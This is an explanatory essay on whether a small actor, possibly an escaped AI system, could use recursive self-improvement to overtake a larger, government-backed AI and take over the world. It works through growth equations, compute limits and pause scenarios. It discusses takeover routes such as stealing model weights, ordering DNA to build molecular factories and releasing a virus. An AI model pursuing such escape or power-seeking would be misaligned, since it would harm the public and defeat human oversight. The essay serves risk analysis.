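# Could a single actor with a weaker self-improving AI take over the world against a larger, government-backed system?

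## What does the question ask, and where does it come from?

Since the 1960s, researchers have discussed whether an AI system could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. People who study AI risk have long disagreed about who could gain power this way. Some think a small project could improve its system so fast that no government or company could stop it. Others expect the small project to lose to rivals with more money, hardware and staff.

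The question is whether a small actor could end up ruling over everyone, including a larger side with a better AI system. A small actor is a person, a small team or an escaped AI system with far less money, hardware and staff than the leading developers. For example, it could be three people with a few hundred rented processors and an AI system that can do some AI research by itself, which they set to work on its own software. The larger side could be a company with thousands of researchers and far larger data centres, together with the government that protects it. The company's better system does AI research too.

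### The main terms

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system does research that makes it, or its successor, better at such research. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, a large acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. Self-improvement can also happen without an explosion, because progress fades if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Economists measure the balance between the growing workforce and the rising difficulty with a number called the returns to research effort.

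Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years.

AI developers use compute, or computing power, to train models, to run experiments that test research ideas, and to run copies of finished models. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the product of an expensive training run, but not the developer's data centre.

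Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person one working day. That is enough for the daily work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes a future expert-level system that costs no more to run than current ones. On the same assumptions, a small actor with a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity would have the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, even if it had the same weights.

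In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (as given in Katja Grace's 2014 *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book). Bostrom distinguished having this advantage from choosing to use it. A project that used it might create what he called a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. Whether a technology provides such an advantage also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might be far from enough now.

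### What "weaker" and "government-backed" can mean

A system can be weaker than its rival in at least three ways, and the answer to the question changes with each.

The weaker system may be less capable today. This is the easiest disadvantage to make up if the system improves faster. Suppose the larger side's system is sixteen times better on some measure and doubles every six months, while the small actor's doubles every three. The ratio between them then halves every six months, and the small actor catches up after two years. But the larger side has those two years to use its better system, notice its rival or copy whatever makes the rival improve so quickly.

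A shortage of compute is harder to overcome, because it remains after the software has caught up. To outperform the larger side, the small actor needs an advantage in software efficiency that is greater than the larger side's advantage in hardware. If it has a ten-thousandth of the hardware and its software is a thousand times more efficient, it still produces only a tenth of the larger side's output.

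Finally, the system may improve more slowly. A small actor that starts behind and improves more slowly falls further behind every month. To catch up, it would need something to change, such as a discovery that speeds up its progress or the theft of the larger side's weights. So for a small actor to win by research alone, its system must be weaker only in present capability and compute, and must at some point improve faster than the larger side's.

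"Government-backed" is also ambiguous. It could mean a state laboratory, where public employees build the system and the government holds the weights. It could mean a private company with state contracts and state protection, whose managers still decide much of what it builds and who may use it. Or it could mean a company that has no formal tie to the state but that the state could take over. Grace reports that Bostrom thought large powers might want to monitor AI projects or take control of them if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. In the third case, a small actor that overtakes the company has not yet overtaken the state, which may be able to seize the company's nearest competitor, or its data centres, and carry on.

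Bostrom also saw limits to a state's ability to detect AI projects. Very large projects might be easy to monitor, but small ones designed to be secret from the outset could be hard to trace, which is one of the few advantages of being small. Authorities might also fail to notice, for instance if firms and academics resisted the view that their research was dangerous.

### Where the idea comes from

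In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good described an early version of self-improving AI. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton" for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

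Good's discussion of world politics leaves out small actors. He considered the case in which America and Russia built the first two machines, and supposed that the machines would decide to merge. He also wanted there to be only one machine in the end, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

The better-known version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how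 to keep it under control. The argument does not depend on who owns the machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did more than anyone to popularise the idea that a small project could surge ahead. He defended a fast, local takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Dai and Crowley) summarises their exchange. Byrnes still defends a version of Yudkowsky's view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), under the label "brain in a box in a basement".

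*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes two extremes of AI takeoff. In an extremely local takeoff, there are few leading projects and they publish little. One of them finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that nobody else has, and its system starts to improve itself. The final surge would turn a seven-day lead over the nearest competitor into a large technological gap, and the leading AI can then shut down or restrict any rival. In an extremely global takeoff, many projects with similar systems trade improvements, and each gets most of its progress from the rest of the world. Projects earn more by selling an innovation to everyone than by keeping it, and those that fall behind catch up cheaply.

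Much of the disagreement is about whether improvements spread. Yudkowsky argued that the country with the most knowledge does not pull ever further ahead of the others, because poorer countries can import that knowledge. He contrasted this with the ancestors of humans, who pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He leaned towards the extreme in which a single AI project pulls away from the rest, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be very large.

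The seven-day example shows why a slight lead could matter, but it gives only limited support to the case for a small actor that starts in second place. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom argued that in an accelerating takeoff, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Acceleration favors whichever side speeds up first, so it hurts the small actor if the larger side does so first. The classic story therefore needs the small project to take the lead before the large ones start to accelerate, perhaps while they are still working on an inferior method.

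Bostrom asked whether a single project would get far enough ahead to dictate the future or whether many would advance together. He thought a faster takeoff would widen the gap between projects, and that the spread of ideas would also affect it. In some historical technology races the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. He left open how big the winning project would be. If researchers published enough of the necessary insights, a small team might be able to combine them and complete the work. He also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it, which may be much smaller.

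The process Good imagined has since begun to appear in the largest companies. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August while people supervised it only at a high level. One of their worries is that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. This would be like the seven-day gulf Yudkowsky described, but with the larger side ahead.

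### The steps a takeover would need

For a small actor to take over the world, its AI would have to improve itself, overtake the larger side's AI, convert its capability into power, and then withstand the response.

The first step requires the system to keep finding improvements using the hardware the small actor can get. Each round must make the system better at carrying out the next, so a few good results are not enough.

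To overtake the larger side, the weaker system has to pass the best system that side has, including any it has not released, while that system also keeps improving. Grace made a related point in the discussion below her summary. Before a system's own research drives most of its improvement, most of its gains come from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed during this period.

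Informal versions of the story tend to hurry through the conversion step. An AI system with excellent ideas still needs money, machines, weapons or people who will do what it wants. In Yudkowsky's example, a system first rewrites its software or buys or steals more hardware, and then becomes able to design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories. Each stage would have to work in the physical world without anyone stopping it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat growth in AI capability, faster technological development and rapid industrial expansion as separate developments. They expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues likewise allow that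 even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments and new supply chains take time.

In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A 1,000-fold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He wrote that such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. One reader, diegocaleiro, replied that a project need not outproduce everyone. It could target a small, well-chosen part of the world, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. This is a fair objection to the 10,000-fold figure, because economic output is only an indirect measure of the ability to win a conflict. But theft and attacks on armies invite a response, so the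 project's success would depend more on winning the resulting conflict.

To withstand that response, the small actor must keep its hardware running and its people free after others learn what it is doing. Christiano thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would have been surprised if the world were still that unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

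The four steps affect one another, so their chances can't just be multiplied, which would give about 6% if each had an even chance. A system that improves fast enough might overtake its rivals before they notice, then find ways around the later obstacles. For this reason, Yudkowsky held that large enough returns on self-improvement would produce a single winner almost regardless of everything else. Disagreement about the first step therefore often extends to the other three.

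### Damage, overtaking and rule

Doing great damage requires much less than taking over the world. An attacker could do it without having the best AI or surviving the response. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each patient. An actor with the weaker system could therefore cause a disaster that the stronger system could not prevent in time. If the attacker also perished, however, it would not have taken over the world.

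An actor could overtake its rivals without causing damage or ruling the world. A small team could build the best AI system in the world and then sell it, or lose it to a government. Grace noted that all the copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. She described this as the usual outcome for new technologies.

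Lasting rule is the hardest form of takeover to achieve. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction or the threat of it, and could require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. A small actor that had beaten every current rival would still have to stop defeated states, other companies and perhaps its own members from building a system that could challenge it.

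## Can a weaker AI that improves itself overtake a stronger one?

In the equations researchers use to describe AI progress, a developer with worse software and less compute never overtakes a rival that keeps working. It may improve quickly, but the rival improves too and has more resources. So a small actor needs something to offset its smaller hardware, such as much better software, or it needs the larger side to slow down or stop.

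### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues model AI progress with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, or how much AI capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour, which can come from people or AI systems.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what a developer gains by adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, some of the extra work is wasted, for example because researchers repeat each other's work. The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a high β, improving good software by 10% takes much more work than improving bad software by 10%.

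Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software itself. A developer that halves the compute a model needs can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues write this as E = kA, where k is a constant for a given stock of compute. A developer with ten times as many chips has a k ten times as large. Putting kA in place of E and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is the proportion by which it improves each month:

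growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, it stays constant.

Inferring labour from software quality is fairly safe when research makes a model cheaper to run. It is less safe when research makes the model more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable model replaces. Chan and colleagues assume that labour rises in proportion to software quality, which they call "potentially questionable".

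### How large is r?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast research effort grew with how fast software improved. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes this comparison for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI system learns by trial and error). It uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort.

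Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, just above the threshold of 1 at its lower end. The intervals for the other two fields include values below 1, and the wider one runs from about 0.4 to 2.7.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that uses figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In that period, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while they estimate that software efficiency grew about threefold. Weighting compute and staff by their rough shares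 of research spending gives an r of about 0.96. The true value could be higher, because this method ignores research done outside the company, which OpenAI also drew on. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1 if they allow for the compute that experiments need.

Chan and colleagues give further reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. The estimates come from years when compute grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The estimates may also understate the effect of greater intelligence, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

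Chan and colleagues' central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields. If these are right, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The researchers start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to halve the compute needed for training. The second doubling would then take about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. The 17 months begin when AI systems do all the research, which they don't yet do.

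The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that λ is at most 1 in the economic model behind the equation, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still fast, so the result depends more on whether r is above 1 than on the exact value of λ.

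### Two developers with the same compute

Chan and colleagues apply their equation to one developer. The calculations here and in the next part, which are not theirs, apply it to two developers racing each other, with the same λ and β for both.

Suppose that the two have equal compute and that the follower is four months behind. The average estimates above apply to both, and both start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader, four months later. The leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the follower's at the start and about 18 times as good by month 17. By then, the leader is progressing at ten times the original pace and the follower at only about three times.

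The follower is still four months behind, but four months now covers much more progress. Bostrom described this effect, in which acceleration leaves even a close rival far behind. If r were below 1, the ratio between the two would shrink instead, but the follower would never pass the leader.

A very short lead matters less than the classic story suggests. In Yudkowsky's example, a seven-day lead becomes a large technological gap. With the numbers used here, that lead gives an advantage of about 3% at the start and about 34% by month 17. It would become a huge gap only if progress kept accelerating to far more than ten times its present speed.

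### Two developers with unequal compute

Now suppose that the small actor has less compute but better software. This could happen if it made a series of discoveries before anyone else. Its lead lasts only if its software is already improving at a faster rate than the larger side's. From the growth equation, this requires

A(small) / A(large) > (compute ratio)^(r/(r−1))

where the compute ratio is the larger side's compute divided by the small actor's. The table gives the software advantage that the small actor needs. The middle column uses the average estimates of λ and β.

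| Larger side's compute advantage | r = 1.2 | r = 1.39 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 million times | 3,900 times | 130 times |
| 100 times | 1 trillion times | 15 million times | 17,000 times |
| 10,000 times | 10^24 times | 230 trillion times | 280 million times |

Software ten times as good does not make up for having a tenth of the compute. It gives the small actor as much research labour as its larger rival, but the small actor has already made the easier improvements, which the rival has yet to make. With equal labour, the rival therefore improves faster and catches up.

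At one doubling every 4.5 months, developers would need about two years and eight months to improve software 130-fold, and about seven and a half years to improve it a millionfold. A small actor would need a software lead that large over everyone else to hold off a rival with only ten times its compute.

If r is 1 or less, the larger side eventually takes the lead, however large the small actor's head start. For example, assume λ and β both equal 1, the larger side has ten times the compute, and the small actor's software is ten times as good. If the larger side doubles its software quality every 4.5 months, the small actor needs 45 months for each doubling, and the larger side catches up after about 17 months. Seventeen months of better software could still matter a great deal if the small actor used them well, but it could not keep its lead through research alone.

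These results might not apply if the small actor's r were higher than its rival's, perhaps because it had found a different way to build AI instead of using the same method with fewer chips.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats developers as working alone. If improvements spread between them, the gap in the first example would be narrower. But a small actor would also find it harder to keep a software advantage, since the larger side could learn how the small actor's system works.

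The calculations also hold compute fixed. A company that saw a rival catching up could buy more chips or shift some from serving customers to research. A small actor has fewer ways to increase its research compute.

A further assumption is that AI does all the research on both sides. The weaker system is less likely to manage this, since even the best systems still need people for some work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A company with thousands of researchers can assign people to such tasks, but a team of three would soon have too few people to keep up with its AI.

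AI systems also need data to learn from. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028, according to work that Chan and colleagues cite. Developers have partly solved this problem in mathematics and coding, where a system can try many answers and check which ones work. This method partly suits AI research, where a system can test a change and measure the result, but it suits fields such as biology less well. A small actor might therefore make its AI better at writing software without giving it the skills needed to gain power.

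The equation has no upper limit, either. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. The leader would reach those limits first and slow down, so the follower would close much of the software gap. If both sides had nearly the best possible software, the one with more compute would still have more AI labour.

Another problem is that A measures efficiency, which developers can improve without making an AI more intelligent. Ord notes that a model based on efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. If the leader's software is 18 times better, it can run 18 times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, but this does not mean its AI is 18 times as clever. We also cannot tell from this gap whether the lead would be large enough to defeat a state.

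### How long each round takes

When r is above 1, the equation eventually gives an infinite result. In the first example, the leader's software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Researchers usually treat this as a sign that the equation fits only part of the process, not as a literal prediction.

Ord examines what it would take for growth to come close to this pattern. The equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build the better system, and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

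If every round of self-improvement takes three months, there are only four rounds in a year. Growth can still be very fast, because each round can multiply the system's ability by more than the last. But however large the gains, ability can't become infinite within a fixed period unless the rounds shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, all of them together take four years. If the rounds instead shrink to a half, a third, then a quarter of the first, and so on, the total time has no limit, and ability never becomes infinite.

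Ord thinks the time between generations of a self-improving AI is very unlikely to shrink towards zero. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that helps it plan and use tools, in seconds. Designing a better initial training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Quick changes like rewriting the scaffold affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out if the rest stays the same. Training is a major obstacle, since Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more. AI could shorten these runs by making training more efficient, but how much is unclear.

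He suggests that progress in an intelligence explosion might accelerate at first, as AI takes over more of the research and shortens each round. Once the rounds can get no shorter, software might keep improving at a high but constant rate, and later level off.

If progress in the first example, where the developers are equal, sped up tenfold and then stayed at that pace, the gap between the leader and the follower would keep widening for a while before settling at about 220 times. This is an extrapolation from Chan and colleagues' numbers, and Ord does not make it. It suggests that a minimum generation time would limit the leader's advantage without making it small.

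The minimum generation time is likely to be longer for a small actor, because training the same model on a tenth of the chips takes about ten times as long. The small actor could concentrate on quick changes, such as better scaffolds, but Ord expects the gains from these to run out first. So generation time weakens the case for a sudden surge by any actor, especially one with few chips.

Ord does not conclude that self-improvement is safe, since even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. He also warns that short-term measurements can't show whether an explosion is under way, because slow growth can later become much faster.

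### Whether the process sustains itself today

The calculations so far start from complete automation, so they don't show how strong the effect is now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate. It maps how better AI leads to still better AI, and measures each link by how much one thing changes when another improves. Multiplying these effects around a loop gives the loop's overall strength.

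They looked for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if developers add no more staff or compute. They found that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for this but appear to be getting stronger. A system could also get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at a broad range of useful work, and they distinguish between the two.

The estimate is tentative. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call its numbers "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They list several things that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data and compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

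If they are right about the present, a developer that wants its progress to keep accelerating still has to add people and chips, and the larger side can add far more of both. If the acceleration becomes self-sustaining, that will probably happen first where the AI systems are best, which also favours the larger side.

### When the leader slows or stops

A follower has a much better chance against a leader that stops improving. The leading company might stop training because its systems had become hard to control, or because a government ordered it to. The follower would then have a fixed target, and anything it learned from the leader would bring it closer.

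Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this situation with two rival countries, one of which is ahead. The country behind improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. In the simplest version, its speed is

a + δ · G

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the gap is wide, the follower has much to copy. As the gap narrows, less remains, and the follower has to rely more on its own research. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

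(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a) months

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is longer than one might expect from the size of the lead. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion provides 81% of its progress at the start. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A short pause does little harm to such a lead. By a rough calculation from Gan's numbers, a one-month halt lets the follower close about an eighth of the gap.

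If the leader slows down without stopping, the result depends on whether it still moves at least as fast as a, the speed of the follower's own research. If it does, it never loses its lead, because the follower gains less from diffusion as it catches up and would gain nothing once level. A slower leader is eventually overtaken unless it reaches the end of the race first. In Gan's example, the leader normally uses half of its compute to make its AI more capable, but it can cut this share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead. If it cuts the share to 0.5% and uses a quarter of its compute for safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

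The leader needs so little because the follower's own research is weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its own compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even without copying anything. So a halt is far more dangerous when the rival has large data centres of its own.

A leader can also stay ahead and still have little time to respond. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader slows down whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe gets too high. The follower never passes the leader, but at one point it gets close enough that it could pass within six weeks if the leader stopped.

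A pause in AI development becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, because the supply of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even while both countries have agreed to stop improving their AI. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two. The gap in capability is the same each time, but a follower that waits longer has more hardware to close it with.

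These figures come from a scenario, so they are not forecasts. Gan took the follower's six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The share of progress due to diffusion follows from those choices, and nobody has measured it directly.

Gan's follower is also a country, with far more compute than three people could rent. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so an actor with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute does its own research at a hundredth of the leader's speed. A rough extension of the model suggests that such an actor, starting six months behind, would need about 27 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. This assumes that it learns from the leader as easily as Gan's follower does and adds chips at the same rate. The leader could avoid being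 caught by keeping a ten-thousandth of its usual research compute in use, if the two were equally good at research.

The small actor would probably find it harder than this to learn from the leader, because using the leader's ideas can require large training runs. If it stole the leader's model weights, however, it would catch up immediately.

A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still lose to it. Gan considers a follower that secretly continues its research while the leader pauses for three years. The follower passes the leader's frozen system after 12 months, but it then has nobody to copy, and its own research is too slow to keep it ahead. By the time the leader restarts, its compute has grown 64-fold. Less than four months later, it beats the follower to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every scientific field.

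A small actor that passed a paused leader would be in the same position with far fewer chips. It would have to turn its temporary lead into power before the larger side resumed work. To rule, it would also have to keep the larger side from ever resuming.

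## How much does computing power limit self-improvement?

The growth equation includes compute only through the number of AI researchers a developer can run. But those researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and the developer needs more to train a better system from their findings. A shortage at any of these stages can hold up the whole process. For example, a small actor might run hundreds of AI researchers that propose good experiments, then wait weeks for its few processors to carry out each one.

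### Running the researchers

Chan and colleagues got the earlier figure of 20 million AI researchers by dividing OpenAI's daily output of about 10^13 tokens by the 5 × 10^5 tokens that a day of research takes. The 5 × 10^5 figure comes from a benchmark in which models spent up to eight hours on AI research tasks.

To repeat the calculation for one server, we need to know how many tokens a processor can generate. The method follows *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It calculated that OpenAI runs its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, which are Nvidia processors for AI data centres. If these together generate 10^13 tokens a day, each generates about 21 million a day, or 240 a second. A server with eight of them generates about 170 million a day, enough to run about 330 researchers, and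 OpenAI could run 60,000 times as many.

Epoch AI also made its own estimate of the workforce, based partly on how fast people think and partly on how many tokens models use for software tasks. It compared this with the result of an older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain. The table shows each result scaled down to one server.

| Basis of the estimate | Workers OpenAI could run | Workers on eight processors |
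|---|---|---|
| Tokens used on AI research tasks | 20 million (2 million to 200 million) | 330 (33 to 3,300) |
| Human thinking speed and tokens used on software tasks | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | 120 (7 to 5,000) |
| Computing power of a human brain | 100,000 | 2 |

The figures for the server are probably too high because they assume it is as efficient as the average processor in a huge fleet, which can handle many requests at once. A leading model might not even fit in the memory of eight processors.

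Even so, 330 expert workers would be a large staff for a team of three, and might be enough to do great damage, for instance by breaking into computer networks. But to overtake the larger side, the small actor has to compete with a workforce 60,000 times as large. To rule, it would also need to move some of its copies from research to managing people and machines.

The larger side's advantage in research speed is smaller than its advantage in hardware. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, 60,000 times the hardware makes research about 245 times as fast.

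Extra copies may help even less on some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements at low cost, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to spending on their work fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact dollar amounts are unreliable. On a task like this, a small actor could afford almost all the improvements the agents can find. But the larger side could find the same ones, so they would not help the small actor catch up.

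### Training a successor

Training a current AI model on one server could take years. Epoch AI's figures imply that a server with eight H100s performs about 1.7 × 10^20 calculations a day when it runs models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.3 × 10^22 calculations as the training budget of a notable model in 2023. At that rate, the server would need about 11 weeks to train one. The paper also cites an estimate that such budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2026, the server would need about 15 years to train a model of the current size. Processors work at different speeds when training models than when running them, so both times could be several times too long or too short.

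Better training methods can make up for missing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then need a method ten times as efficient to train an equally capable model. They estimate that ten times the compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This is close to the 16-point difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. The server in the example has a 60,000th of the hardware, a gap of almost five tenfold steps.

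A small actor can avoid much of the cost of training by starting with a model that someone else has trained. It still has to find improvements, and leading companies have used most of their compute looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

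An AI system might need fewer experiments if it could think harder about which ones to run. It could design them more carefully, try them on a small scale first, or discard bad ideas without testing them. Sceptics reply that nobody knows whether an idea works until someone tries it, however many researchers have thought about it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They start from a version of the growth equation in which progress depends on research effort, F, and effort depends on both research compute, K, and labour, L:

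F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. A developer with little compute can make up for it with labour if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the shortage caps its research effort.

Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight, and better software gives a developer a thousand times as much labour on the same chips. If σ is 0.5, the developer's research effort slightly less than doubles, and no amount of further labour would raise it past twice its original level. If σ is 2.58, one of the two main estimates below, the same labour raises research effort more than 300-fold.

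When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If labour and compute are easy to exchange, a company should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the simplest version, they fit the equation

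ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. They found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee.

The other version of their model accounts for the growing size of AI systems, because a company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn what works for them. Whitfill and Wu therefore count the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its latest model, rather than its total research compute, by adding training compute to the equation. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour produces no progress unless the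 number of large experiments also rises.

The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a large experiment. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But models grew so quickly that the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

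Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make their estimate near zero badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies experiments use about nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third as much, though the two sources may define experiments differently. A different constant ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but there is little reason to think the ratio stayed constant.

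The high estimate has weaknesses too. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. A value close to 1 would also seriously hinder an explosion, because with the average estimates of λ and β given earlier, σ equal to 1 would allow one only if compute had a weight below about 28%.

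For a small actor, a high σ means that better software can gradually make up for missing hardware. Each improvement gives it more AI labour, which can replace some of the experiments it lacks the hardware to run. Its rival still has more AI labour and more hardware, so the small actor needs the large software lead described in the previous section.

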